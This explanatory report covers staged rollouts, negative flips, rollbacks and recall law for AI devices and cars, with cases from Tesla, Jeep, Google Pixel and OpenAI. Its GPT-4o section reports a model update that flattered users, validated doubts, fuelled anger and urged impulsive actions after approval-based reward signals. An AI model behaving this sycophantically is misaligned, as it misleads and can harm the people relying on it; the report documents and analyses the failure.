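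The maker can act on a case only if it hears about it. If owners report one case in ten, the probability of a reported fault on any one device falls to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one report is about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a stage of about 300,000 devices, which may be more than a toy maker has sold.

A first stage with no fault reports is only weak evidence that an update is safe. By the same formula, if 20,000 devices produce no reports, the maker can be 95% confident that the rate of reported faults is below about 1 in 6,700. If only one fault in ten is reported, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 670.

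With a language model, each conversation is another chance for a fault to appear. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, and each of 20,000 bears has one conversation a day. After a week and 140,000 conversations, there is a 13% chance that the answer has occurred at least once. If parents report one case in ten, the chance of a report is 1.4%. A week's trial would be very unlikely to reveal the fault, even though a fleet of a million bears would produce it about once a day.

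The formula also assumes that the first devices resemble the rest. A trial in employees' homes may include no small children, and a trial in one country will miss faults that appear only in other languages. Makers get better evidence by choosing devices at random, making sure every hardware revision is included, and comparing complaints with those from similar devices still on the old version.

Server-run models are easier to roll out in stages because the maker can send a small share of conversations to the new model and redirect them to the old one if something goes wrong. The devices don't have to download anything or restart. However, if the maker uses an auto-updated alias, the provider decides when the model changes.

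### Why a model update differs from a code patch

The specifications do not distinguish a good model from a bad one. The Update Framework treats the files it protects as opaque, so it applies the same checks to a program, a text file or a model. A valid signature on a model shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since, but not how it will answer a child.

Engineers can usually read the changed lines in a code patch and work out which functions they affect. The patch can still break other parts, but engineers know where to start looking. Retraining a model may change millions or billions of numbers at once, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "do not explain matches". Engineers have to test the model to find out how its behavior changed.

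An update can raise a model's average accuracy while introducing new errors. Suppose a home robot's old model identifies objects correctly in 9,000 of 10,000 pictures, and its new model does so in 9,200. The new model corrects 500 of the old model's mistakes but gets 300 pictures wrong that the old model got right. These 300 cases, called negative flips, are new to the owner and make up more than a third of the new model's 800 errors.

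The maker cannot work out the number of negative flips from the two accuracy figures alone. In this example it could be anything from zero to 800, because any number of the new model's 800 mistakes could be cases that the old model handled correctly. To find out, the maker has to run both models on the same labelled inputs. It should also check which cases changed, since recognising 500 more socks would not make up for failing to see a dog at the top of the stairs.

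Researchers first studied this problem in systems that advise people. Bansal and colleagues argued in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that users learn when they can trust a model, so an update that improves its accuracy can still make the person and the model perform worse together. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips in image classifiers by training the new model to stay close to the old one's outputs, with more weight on the examples that the old model had classified correctly.

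Language models have the same problem. Echterhoff and colleagues, in *MUSCLE* (2024), trained an adapter, a small addition to an existing model, to make a new version more consistent with its predecessor. The adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. That would help a toy maker, but most of the flips would remain, and the maker would still have to check whether any were dangerous.

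Negative flips are harder to count in conversation because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each test question acceptably, and engineers run it twice without changing it, about 4.75% of the questions (0.95 × 0.05) will appear to go from acceptable to unacceptable. A maker therefore needs to repeat each question several times and compare the difference between the old and new models with the variation within each one.

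Models stored on the device also make updates larger. Android can save space by recording only the differences between old and new blocks of data, which reduces the size of snapshots on Pixel phones by 25% to 40%, according to the Android Open Source Project. This works best when only a few bytes in a block have changed, so it may save less space with a retrained model, in which most of the numbers can change. Keeping the old model takes up more space. The three days that Google's AICore allows are long enough to catch a model that fails to load, but probably not long enough for owners to notice and report a change in its judgement.

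Even when the old model is available, restoring it also undoes the update's improvements. In the robot example, a rollback would recover the 300 lost cases but bring back the 500 errors that the update had corrected. If the new errors are confined to one kind of situation, the maker may do better to keep the new model and handle that situation separately. For instance, the robot could use the old model at night, if both models fit on the device, or stop near any object on the stairs that it cannot identify.

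## What happens when the update itself causes the fault?

A maker that has sent out a bad update must restore the old version or issue a newer one, often before it fully understands the fault. The table compares four cases from 2025 and 2026, and only the last involves a change to an AI model. In the Pixel case, the original danger was in the battery, and Google deliberately made the phones worse to contain it.

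| Case | What changed | How the fault came to light | How long it lasted | Cure | What owners could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, April 2026 | Car software | An engineering car showed it | One day from discovery to the first corrected cars | Forward fix | Use the mirrors, accept the new version |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025 | Software in the unit that connects the car to the network | Cars lost power on the road | About a day until an interim cure | Rollback, with a permanent fix to follow | Postpone the update, avoid some driving modes |
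| Pixel 4a and 6a, 2025 | Battery limits | Overheating batteries | On the 6a, until someone replaces the battery | None for the lost capacity, because the limits were the safety remedy | Claim a new battery, money or a discount |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model behind a chatbot | User feedback and internal signals | Up to five days | Edited instructions, then rollback | Write their own instructions |

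### Tesla's late camera image

If a driver shifted into reverse just after an affected Tesla woke up, the rear-view camera image could stay blank for up to 11 seconds. This violates the US safety standard for rear visibility.

The dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), the form Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 10 April 2026, Tesla's firmware engineers learned that an engineering car running version 2026.8.6 had shown the image late. Tesla stopped releasing that version the same day and began sending out a corrected one, 2026.8.6.1, on 11 April. Engineers then worked until 24 April to identify which customers' cars the fault could affect. Tesla decided on 27 April that the cars did not comply with the standard and filed its report on 4 May.

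The repair began 16 days before Tesla decided on a recall and 83 days before 3 July, the expected mailing date for recall letters in NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026). The recall covers 218,868 US cars, all with the third version of Tesla's onboard computer.

Tesla reported on 4 May that more than 99.92% of these cars had the corrected software, which leaves at most about 175 without it. The version of the report that Tesla refiled with NHTSA on 21 May gives the same figure, so it is unclear whether any of the remaining cars were updated in between.

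By 1 May, Tesla had found 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault, or about one for every 7,500 cars. It knew of no crashes or injuries. The number is low partly because Tesla repaired the fault quickly, and partly because a driver would see the blank image only when reversing within seconds of waking the car. Tesla would probably have found the fault later if it had relied on complaints. The filing does not give the date 2026.8.6 first reached customers, so it is unknown how long they had the fault.

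The filing also does not include Tesla's reason for choosing a forward fix. The usual disadvantage of a forward fix is the time engineers need to write it, but that mattered little here because they needed only a day.

Owners had little to do. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, asks them to check the version number on the touchscreen and accept the pending update if their car has an older version. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* adds that drivers can reverse by using their mirrors and looking over their shoulder, and should book a service appointment if the update keeps failing.

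### Jeep's loss of drive power

The Jeep fault was more dangerous, and the manufacturer, FCA US, learned of it from its customers. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to an update of the telematics unit, which connects the Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrid to the mobile network. The updated unit could fail to communicate fully with the processor that controls the hybrid drive, which could then restart while the car was moving, causing a loss of power without warning. Some owners said this had happened at highway speed, according to Slashdot's *Software Update Bricks Some Jeep 4xe Hybrids Over the Weekend* (2025).

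Jeep released the update on Friday 10 October 2025. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that a Jeep representative on an owners' forum said the company had cancelled it the same day. Many cars had already downloaded it, so on Saturday the representative told owners who had not installed it to keep postponing the installation. That evening Jeep sent an automatic fix that restored the previous software, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, an article on the car sales site Cars.com.

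The recall report's chronology starts only on Tuesday 14 October, when FCA US opened a safety investigation. NHTSA telephoned the same day to report more than 200 complaints, and Canada's transport regulator had seven. FCA US had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports, all from the previous five days, but knew of no accidents or injuries. It decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect and used its update records to identify the 24,238 vehicles involved.

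NHTSA had therefore received about one complaint for every 120 cars within days. Tesla's much lower rate is not directly comparable because it is based on different kinds of reports, but drivers are very likely quicker to report a car that stops than a screen that stays blank for a few seconds.

The recall report describes the interim fix only as "an update to the backend policy", which probably means a setting on the company's servers, and does not call it a rollback. The evidence that Jeep restored the old version comes from the press. *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) also reports that restoring it was safe because the update had not patched anything critical.

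FCA US treated the rollback as temporary and said a final remedy was under development. *Loss of drive power from over-the-air software update* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's recall entry, shows that the final remedy was still under development after the company mailed interim letters on 20 November. The template for those letters, FCA US's *Important Safety Recall*, says that no remedy is available yet and does not mention the rollback. Owners whose cars had been rolled back in October would have read, more than a month later, that their cars could still lose power on the road.

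Cars seemed to keep working if their owners had not accepted the pop-up request to install the update, according to Jalopnik's *Some Jeep Hybrids Bricked After Disastrous Weekend OTA Software Update*. Jeep advised owners who had accepted it, but had not yet lost power, to avoid the hybrid and electric modes. To receive the fix, they had to leave the car on for at least ten minutes somewhere with good mobile coverage, then turn it off and on again. Some had already had their cars towed to dealers, who did not know what the problem was, Jalopnik reports. On 23 October, FCA US told dealers to stop selling affected cars (*New Safety Recall Advanced Communication*, 2025).

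### Google's battery limits

On 8 January 2025, Google began sending an automatic update to every Pixel 4a, a phone from 2020. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* (2025) describes the purpose as improving "the stability of their battery's performance". It acknowledges that some phones will hold less charge and charge less well, but does not say how much less.

Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) worked out from the code that the update lowered the maximum battery voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts on phones whose battery cells came from one of two suppliers. This 11% cut shrank the usable voltage range by 43%, from 1.15 to 0.65 volts, because the phone cannot use the battery below 3.3 volts. Charge is not spread evenly over that range, so the loss of charge has to be read from the phone's own charging curve. On that curve,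 3.95 volts had previously meant 56% full, so their owners lost about 44% of the usable charge. The update also halved the maximum charging speed.

The Pixel 6a update followed on 8 July. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) describes the danger more directly and lists the update as mandatory because some batteries might overheat. An affected phone displays a warning after 375 charge cycles. At 400, it starts to limit capacity and charging until someone replaces the battery. Google gives no capacity figure for this model either.

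Google also made it harder to return to earlier software. 9to5Google's *Google removes old Pixel 4a updates after battery patch* (2025) reports that the company took down every earlier version of the 4a's software, apparently on 22 January. This also affected owners whose batteries were sound, since Google had no practical way to control who downloaded the files. 9to5Google's *Google removes Pixel 6a factory images prior to mandatory battery update* reports that Google removed the 6a's files before that phone's update had started. A security update in May had already raised the 6a's anti-rollback version, and Google warned that phones with that update could no longer start older builds of Android 15.

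Blocking the old software is easier to defend here than it would have been for Tesla or Jeep, because reinstalling it would have removed the protection against overheating. The objection is that owners lost much of what they had paid for, and Google did not clearly tell 4a owners why. In a recall notice, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC, 2025) warns more plainly that the 4a's battery may overheat and could cause fire or burns. For the 6a, the ACCC reports incidents that caused serious burn injuries.

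In both Australian recalls, the owner keeps the phone and the update is the remedy. The notices attribute to Google the claim that the update reduces the risk, and they tell owners that consumer law may entitle them to a refund or replacement. In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards published safety reports on both phones in November 2025 and described the updates as corrective action, according to Leigh Day's *Google Pixel models and Fitbit watches safety report over fire risk* (2025).

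It is uncertain how well the limits work. Android Authority's *A fifth Pixel 6a just caught fire* (2025) reports a user's claim that a phone caught fire in July 2025 despite having the update. One such claim is not enough to judge the limits, particularly as they are inactive below 400 charge cycles.

Google offered owners of affected phones a free battery, a payment or a discount on another Pixel, but only for a year. On the 6a, the limits start at 400 cycles. Owners could claim earlier, but Google suggested that those who wanted a new battery wait until then. The offer ended on 8 July 2026, so an owner who followed that advice and used the phone lightly could have reached 400 cycles too late to get a free battery.

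### What carries over to AI devices

The faults in these three cases had physical symptoms that engineers could measure, such as a blank screen, a loss of power or an overheating battery. Tesla's engineers could also test the corrected version against a legal standard, but the maker of a home robot that has become worse at recognising the dog has no comparable standard.

The methods for limiting the damage from a faulty update apply better to AI devices. Their makers also need to be able to stop a release within hours and to know which version each device is running. Without its update records, FCA US could not have separated the 24,238 affected Jeeps from identical ones that never received the update.

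The Jeep case also shows the risk of updating one layer at a time. The faulty software was in the communications unit, but the part controlling the drive restarted. In a talking toy, a new speech-recognition model could cause a similar problem if it transcribed children's words in a form the safety filter did not recognise, and testing the model and the filter separately would not reveal it.

After the update, affected Pixel 4a phones no longer estimated how long charging would take. Android Authority's analysis suggests that Google turned this feature off because it had not updated the AI models behind it for the reduced battery capacity. The battery no longer behaved as it had when Google built those models. Similarly, a firmware update that alters a robot's camera settings could make its vision model less accurate, and the maker might not think to retest a model it had not changed.

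### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

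The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the replies that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

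Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

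OpenAI's A/B test failed because it measured approval, through ratings, preferences between replies and usage, and people often approve of flattery. A larger test of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The chance that a staged rollout will catch a fault therefore depends on what the maker measures as well as how many devices are included. A toy company that judged a new model by how long children talked to it could make the same mistake.

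OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the model's system instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI could return everyone to the old version because both versions ran on its own servers, so it only had to redirect users' messages. Nobody had to accept a download or park in an area with good reception, and no device could block the older version. Tesla's update was unusually successful, but as many as 175 cars could still have been without it after more than three weeks. Even so, OpenAI did not switch all its traffic at once, to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

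The same central control had distributed the faulty update just as efficiently. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and they got no pop-up that let them postpone the update. OpenAI had not announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users could write custom instructions asking for franker answers, but first they had to notice that the model had changed. OpenAI has since promised to announce such updates, test for sycophancy before release and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

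A rollback leaves behind whatever the faulty version has stored. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. If a talking bear keeps a running summary of its conversations, as the research system ToyTalk does, the summaries from a flattering model would remain after the rollback, and the restored model would read them before its next reply. To remove that influence, the maker would have to delete the summaries from the affected days, which would also erase the bear's record of everything else the child had told it.

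## When does a software fix count as a recall?

Whether a remote fix counts as a recall depends on which law applies. Australia's regulator treated Google's Pixel battery updates as recalls, whereas Britain's called them corrective action. The classification can determine whether owners get a formal notice and a choice of remedies or only the update.

### Three definitions

Suppose a home robot's vision model sometimes fails to detect a toddler sitting on the floor, and the robot drives into the child. The maker could send out a better vision model, switch off every robot remotely or ask owners to return them.

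In the United States, the rules on mandatory recall notices define a recall as any one or more of the actions required by an order under certain provisions of the Consumer Product Safety Act (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). CustomsMobile's *§ 1115.25*, a copy of the regulations checked in February 2026, has the same wording. The actions can include notifying the public, stopping distribution, and repairing, replacing or refunding the product. An order that only stopped distribution would therefore technically be a recall in the US, while EU law would call it a withdrawal.

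Mandatory recall orders are rare. The CPSC's 2013 *Voluntary Remedial Actions and Guidelines for Voluntary Recall Notices* reported no mandatory recall notices since January 2010, compared with more than 1,000 voluntary programmes. In practice, the meaning of "recall" therefore comes from agreements with companies. The CPSC (2017) says recalls generally include public notice and a remedy such as repair, replacement or refund. A remote patch that improves a robot's vision model would be a repair, so it can be a recall. A remote shutdown is harder to classify, because a robot that no longer works has not been repaired. The maker would probably have to offer a replacement or refund as well.

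The EU's General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) defines a recall more narrowly, as "any measure aimed at achieving the return of a product" that consumers already have (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). Neither the new model nor the shutdown would bring any robots back, so neither is a recall by itself. Both could still be corrective measures, a wider category that includes recalls and withdrawals.

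The regulation is not entirely consistent on this point. It lists repair among the remedies for a recall and lets consumers do the repair themselves with a free software update, in which case the robot stays in the home. The most plausible reading is that a maker can announce a recall and use an update as the remedy, but that an update sent without a recall announcement is not a recall. The European Union's guidelines for businesses do not resolve the question, because their examples of corrective measures include recalls, stopping sales and warning consumers, but not remote patches.

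The third definition, in the EU AI Act, includes remote shutdown. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a recall as returning an AI system to its provider or "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. A patch that leaves the system running is not a recall. The Act's article on corrective action, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, lists bringing a system into conformity separately from withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. The Act therefore treats disabling both as a form of recall and as a separate option.

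The AI Act's definition also fits household products poorly, because it concerns systems made available to "deployers". Securiti, a data security company, explains that this term excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional activity. Under a literal reading of the Act, switching off robots sold only to families might not be a recall, although the maker would still have to correct a system that broke the rules. The amendments of July 2026 kept the definition, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they delayed the duties for high-risk AI in already regulated products by 12 months.

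| Measure | US consumer product law | EU General Product Safety Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote patch | Can be a recall, as a repair | Not a recall by itself, but can be the remedy in one | Not a recall |
| Remote shutdown | Probably needs a replacement or refund as well | Not a recall by itself | A recall, if the system was made available to deployers |
| Physical return | A recall when part of a replacement or refund | A recall | A recall, with the same condition |

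### What US makers must report and offer

Section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to report certain product problems to the CPSC immediately. This duty mainly applies when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard", or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A defect is a substantial product hazard if it creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, given factors such as the number of defective products and the severity of the risk.

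A product can have a defect even if the factory made it exactly as designed. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives the example of a garage fan advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. If the fan does not switch on, it is defective even if nobody knows why it failed. The example is relevant to AI devices because engineers often cannot trace a model's mistake to a particular cause. A robot that drives into toddlers would be a similar case. It is less clear how the CPSC would treat a device that causes no physical harm.

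The CPSC interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, but it cannot wait for someone to get hurt. It must report even if it sends out a patch. If the robot's maker had clear evidence of the danger on Monday and corrected every robot by Wednesday, it would still have had to report by Tuesday. Failure to report can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

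A report does not automatically lead to a recall, and CPSC staff often conclude that a reported defect creates no substantial hazard. If the defect does create one, the Commission can hold a hearing and order the company to notify the public and to repair, replace or refund the product. Since a 2008 change in the law, the Commission has chosen the remedy instead of the company. It can reduce the refund to allow for use if the consumer has had the product for a year or more.

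The 2008 law also requires the Commission to consider whether a repair changes a product's intended functionality when it judges whether an approved plan is effective or appropriate. This matters for software because the easiest way to make a feature safe is often to remove it. An update that kept the robot out of any room with a child in it might prevent collisions, but in some homes the robot would hardly move.

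Companies willing to recall a product quickly can apply for the Fast Track programme. The CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* requires a full report and a plan ready to start within 20 working days. The company must offer a full refund, or a replacement or repair that it has fully tested and can support with technical documents. It must also issue a joint news release with the CPSC, post notices on its website and social media, and write to its distributors. An archived CPSC page from 2018 adds that the company must stop selling the product immediately.

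The testing requirement should discourage hurried patches, but it is harder to meet when the fix is a new vision model than when it corrects a charging fault, because a new model may get wrong some cases that the old one got right (negative flips).

### What the EU regulation adds

Under the GPSR, companies may sell only products that are safe in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, for as long as people use them. The safety assessment must take account of a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" when its nature requires this. It must also cover separate items that determine or change how the product works, which seem to include an AI model run on a server. A maker that plans to replace a robot's AI model every few months therefore has good reason to assess both the version it sells and how it will control later changes.

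Whether software can be a product in its own right is disputed. The European Commission's guidelines count apps, software and chatbots as products, according to *New guidance on the General Product Safety Regulation* (2025) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In a later article, Taylor Wessing (2025) calls the inclusion of pure software questionable, given how the regulation was made. The Commission's reading is also hard to reconcile with the definition of a recall, since a consumer cannot return a chatbot in any ordinary sense.

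The GPSR requires a manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous to immediately correct the problem, inform consumers and notify national authorities through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway. These duties do not apply to products covered by the EU's harmonised product laws, which set their own requirements for corrective action. Those laws include the rules for toys and radio equipment, so they cover most connected AI devices. The GPSR's general safety duty applies to products covered by those laws only for risks that the laws leave out.

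The GPSR's provisions on accidents, consumer notices and remedies still apply to these devices. A manufacturer must notify the authorities without undue delay when its product causes a death or serious harm to someone's health or safety, even if the harm is temporary. Unlike the US duty to report defects, this duty applies only after an accident. If the robot knocked a toddler over without hurting them, the maker might not have to file an accident report, although it would still have to deal with the danger.

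When companies recall a product or issue a safety warning (information consumers need to use a product safely), they must directly contact every affected consumer they can identify, using the customer data they already have. Online marketplaces have a similar duty. If companies cannot reach everyone directly, they must also publicise the notice widely.

Under the regulation, a recall notice must have the headline "Product safety recall" and tell people to stop using the product immediately. It must not use words that make the risk seem smaller, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary", or say that no accidents have been reported. By contrast, when the CPSC orders a recall in the US, the notice normally has to give the number of injuries and deaths.

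The company must then offer the consumer a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. A refund must be at least the price the consumer paid, with no deduction for use. The company can offer a single remedy if the others would be impossible or disproportionately expensive compared with it. Makers will probably rely on this exception for software faults, because sending an update to one more robot costs almost nothing. But if the repair takes unreasonably long or causes the consumer serious trouble, the company must refund the price. According to the European Union's guidelines, these claims have no time limit and consumers do not have to prove the product is dangerous.

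All these remedies depend on a recall. If the maker switched off its robots without announcing a recall, owners would have no automatic right to a refund under the GPSR. They could claim against the seller under consumer contract law, or hope that a national authority ordered a recall.

### Nest Protect and INMO Air3

On 21 May 2014, Nest Labs recalled about 440,000 Nest Protect smoke alarms because a feature called Nest Wave could delay the alarm during a fire. The feature let owners silence some alerts by waving an arm near the device. According to the CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), other activity nearby could also prevent the alarm from sounding immediately. The devices had been sold since November 2013 for about $130 each. Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage.

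The repair was an automatic update that disabled Nest Wave. *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014) reports that Nest had announced the update a month before the recall. Nest had stopped selling the alarms in April, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Recall Aftermath Reveals Nest Labs Shipped 440,000 Fire Alarms in U.S*.

The recall changed little for alarms that were already online. Their owners only had to check that the Nest Wave button was off and greyed out, and could then keep using them. The recall mattered more for alarms that had never been connected, because the update could not reach them. Under the notice, their owners had to connect the alarm to their wireless network and link it to a Nest account immediately. The notice also listed a refund as a remedy alongside the repair, which was useful to anyone who had bought the alarm for the disabled feature.

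The Nest update fits the US idea of a repair. Without the refund, though, it would not meet the GPSR's definition of a recall, because the alarms stayed on the ceiling. Even if Nest Wave had used AI to recognise gestures, the update alone would meet the AI Act's definition only if the feature counted as an AI system in its own right.

The second case is the recall of the INMO Air3, smart glasses for AI translation and other tasks. The left temple, the arm that rests on the ear, could overheat during long use. The CPSC's *INMO International Technology Limited Recalls INMO Air3 Smart Glasses* (2026), dated 24 September, covers about 1,643 pairs in the United States, and about 120 more were sold in Canada. INMO had received 10 reports of overheating, including a burning sensation on the face and the left ear.

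INMO used the Fast Track programme and offered a free repair as the only remedy. Owners had to stop using the glasses and contact the company, which would help them update to version V3.16 online. Unlike Nest's update, which installed automatically on connected alarms, this one depended on owners hearing about the recall and acting on it.

The notice has no explanation of how V3.16 prevents overheating. Software can reduce heat by slowing the processor, dimming the display or ending long sessions, and each of these would make the glasses less useful. Customers had paid $900 to $1,300, so some might have preferred a refund. The EU regulation would have required INMO to offer customers a second remedy or show that the exception applied.

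### How many owners respond

Many consumers ignore recalls, which is a weakness of INMO's method as well as of ordinary recalls. The best US figures come from data on 865 closed cases that the CPSC presented at a workshop in July 2017. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65%, meaning that companies or consumers had dealt with 65% of the recalled units. It dates the cases to fiscal years 2014 to 2016, while Kids In Danger's *Two Days at CPSC Talking About Recall Effectiveness and Agency Priorities* (2017) gives 2013 as the starting year.

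The 65% includes units that manufacturers, distributors and shops still had, which are much easier to correct than those in people's homes. Registria (2018) reports CPSC figures for fiscal years 2013 to 2016 in which the correction rate was 6% when companies used only a press release and 50% when they contacted consumers directly. Registria benefits from this comparison because it sells product registration services, but Williams also found that direct notice worked best.

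The gap probably exaggerates the effect of the notice, because companies are more likely to have contact details for buyers of expensive products, and those buyers have more reason to respond. In the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), a speaker says many consumers do not bother with a free remedy, particularly for a cheap product, and may throw the product away. Throwing away a dangerous toy removes the hazard from the home, but the company may never learn of it.

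If half of INMO's American customers responded, roughly 820 pairs of glasses would remain unrepaired, and if only 6% responded, roughly 1,540 would. INMO should be able to get a higher response rate than a press release would, because it sold the glasses only through Amazon, Kickstarter and its own website, all of which collect customers' contact details.

Automatic updates can do far better. In Tesla's camera recall, nearly every affected car had the correction within weeks. That result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for other devices, because a car that people drive every day is easier to reach than a toy left in a cupboard.

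The CPSC also has limited information about whether recalls work. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the CPSC used the correction rate as its only measure of effectiveness. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, only 61% of companies submitted more than three-quarters of their monthly progress reports. For connected devices, the maker's records of installed software versions would be more reliable than a count of replies.

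The type of remedy may also affect how people respond to a recall. Kids In Danger's *New KID Report and Consumer Survey Reveal Need for Improvements* reports that people offered only a repair rated their recall lower and were less likely to tell others about it. Unlike an automatic update, an update like INMO's needs the owner's cooperation.

### The dispute over the word

Makers object that "recall" is misleading when a fix arrives over the air, because people expect to have to return the product. *Nest halts sales of Nest Protect smoke alarm* (Digital Trends, 2014) explained that owners did not have to return their alarms, even though the CPSC was calling the action a recall. The EU's compulsory wording strengthens the objection because it tells people to stop using the product immediately, which is right for a robot that still has the fault but wrong for one that has already installed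 the fix.

Frequent recalls for minor software faults might also lead people to ignore recalls for serious ones. Williams reports that participants in the CPSC's workshop suggested distinguishing more clearly between recalls for more and less significant hazards.

The argument for still calling a software fix a "recall" is that a recall brings notice, deadlines and a public record. In the US, this is only partly true of deadlines. A company must report a hazard within 24 hours of learning of it, whatever it calls the fix, but the Fast Track limit of 20 working days applies only to companies that have agreed to a recall.

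A better argument for treating a software fix as a recall is that a recall creates a public record. The CPSC generally cannot disclose a company's section 15 report unless the company consents, the agency files a complaint or publishes a safety finding, or the two settle on a remedy. If a maker reported a fault, patched it and persuaded CPSC staff that no recall was necessary, the public might never hear about it. According to Security Sales & Integration, the Nest recall also revealed publicly for the first time how many alarms the company had shipped.

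A recall notice is most useful for devices that an update has not reached, such as a smoke alarm that was never online or glasses left in a drawer. US law also bans the sale of recalled products, which gives shops and resale sites a reason to keep unpatched units from new buyers that an update without a recall would not give them.

Regulators could answer the makers' objection by using another name, such as "safety update", while keeping the same duties. In the US, this might require little more than changing the headline on the notice, provided the ban on sales still applied. In the EU, a new name could leave owners worse off, because their right to choose between a repair, a replacement and a refund applies only in a recall.

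## What have cars shown about recalls by remote update?

Cars have the longest public record of makers correcting AI functions remotely. For US recalls, that record includes regular counts of how many cars have had the remedy, which are much harder to find for toys or smart glasses. A remote recall can fail because the update never reaches the car, or because it installs correctly but leaves the danger in place. Carmakers have nearly solved the problem of delivering updates. There is much less evidence on whether the updates remove the danger, and the best-documented case, Tesla's Autopilot recall, still has no clear result.

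### How NHTSA gets from complaints to a recall

No US authority approves a car model before it goes on sale. Makers certify that their own cars meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. Its Office of Defects Investigation collects owners' complaints, makers' reports and news coverage, and opens a preliminary evaluation if they suggest a pattern. Four crash reports were enough for it to open the evaluation described in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD).

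During a preliminary evaluation, the agency asks the maker for data and then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis. An engineering analysis is more thorough and can include vehicle tests and research into how drivers use the system. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that this stage typically precedes a recall and usually takes up to 18 months.

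NHTSA can order a recall but usually persuades the maker to start one. A maker that decides its cars have a safety defect must report it to the agency within five working days and must offer owners a free remedy. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy works, it can open a recall query, which is an investigation of the recall itself.

This procedure suits a faulty part such as a brake hose, which stays the same while engineers study it, but driver-assistance software may go through many versions during one investigation. NHTSA therefore has to find out which version each crashed car was running and whether the maker has since changed the behaviour in question.

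### What makers must report about crashes

NHTSA gets much of its evidence on these systems from its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which drive without supervision, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises and remains responsible. Autopilot and FSD are Level 2 systems in Tesla's customer cars.

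A maker must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, such as one in which somebody died or an airbag went off. The 30-second window stops a maker from leaving out crashes in which the system handed back control just before the collision. The current version of NHTSA's order requires the report within five calendar days after the maker learns of the crash. NHTSA also requires monthly reports of less serious crashes, but only for automated driving systems.

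The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, says it significantly eased some of the duties while keeping the basic structure. In a 2026 supporting statement, NHTSA argued for the change on the grounds that shorter reports reduce the burden on companies and focus attention on safety-critical information.

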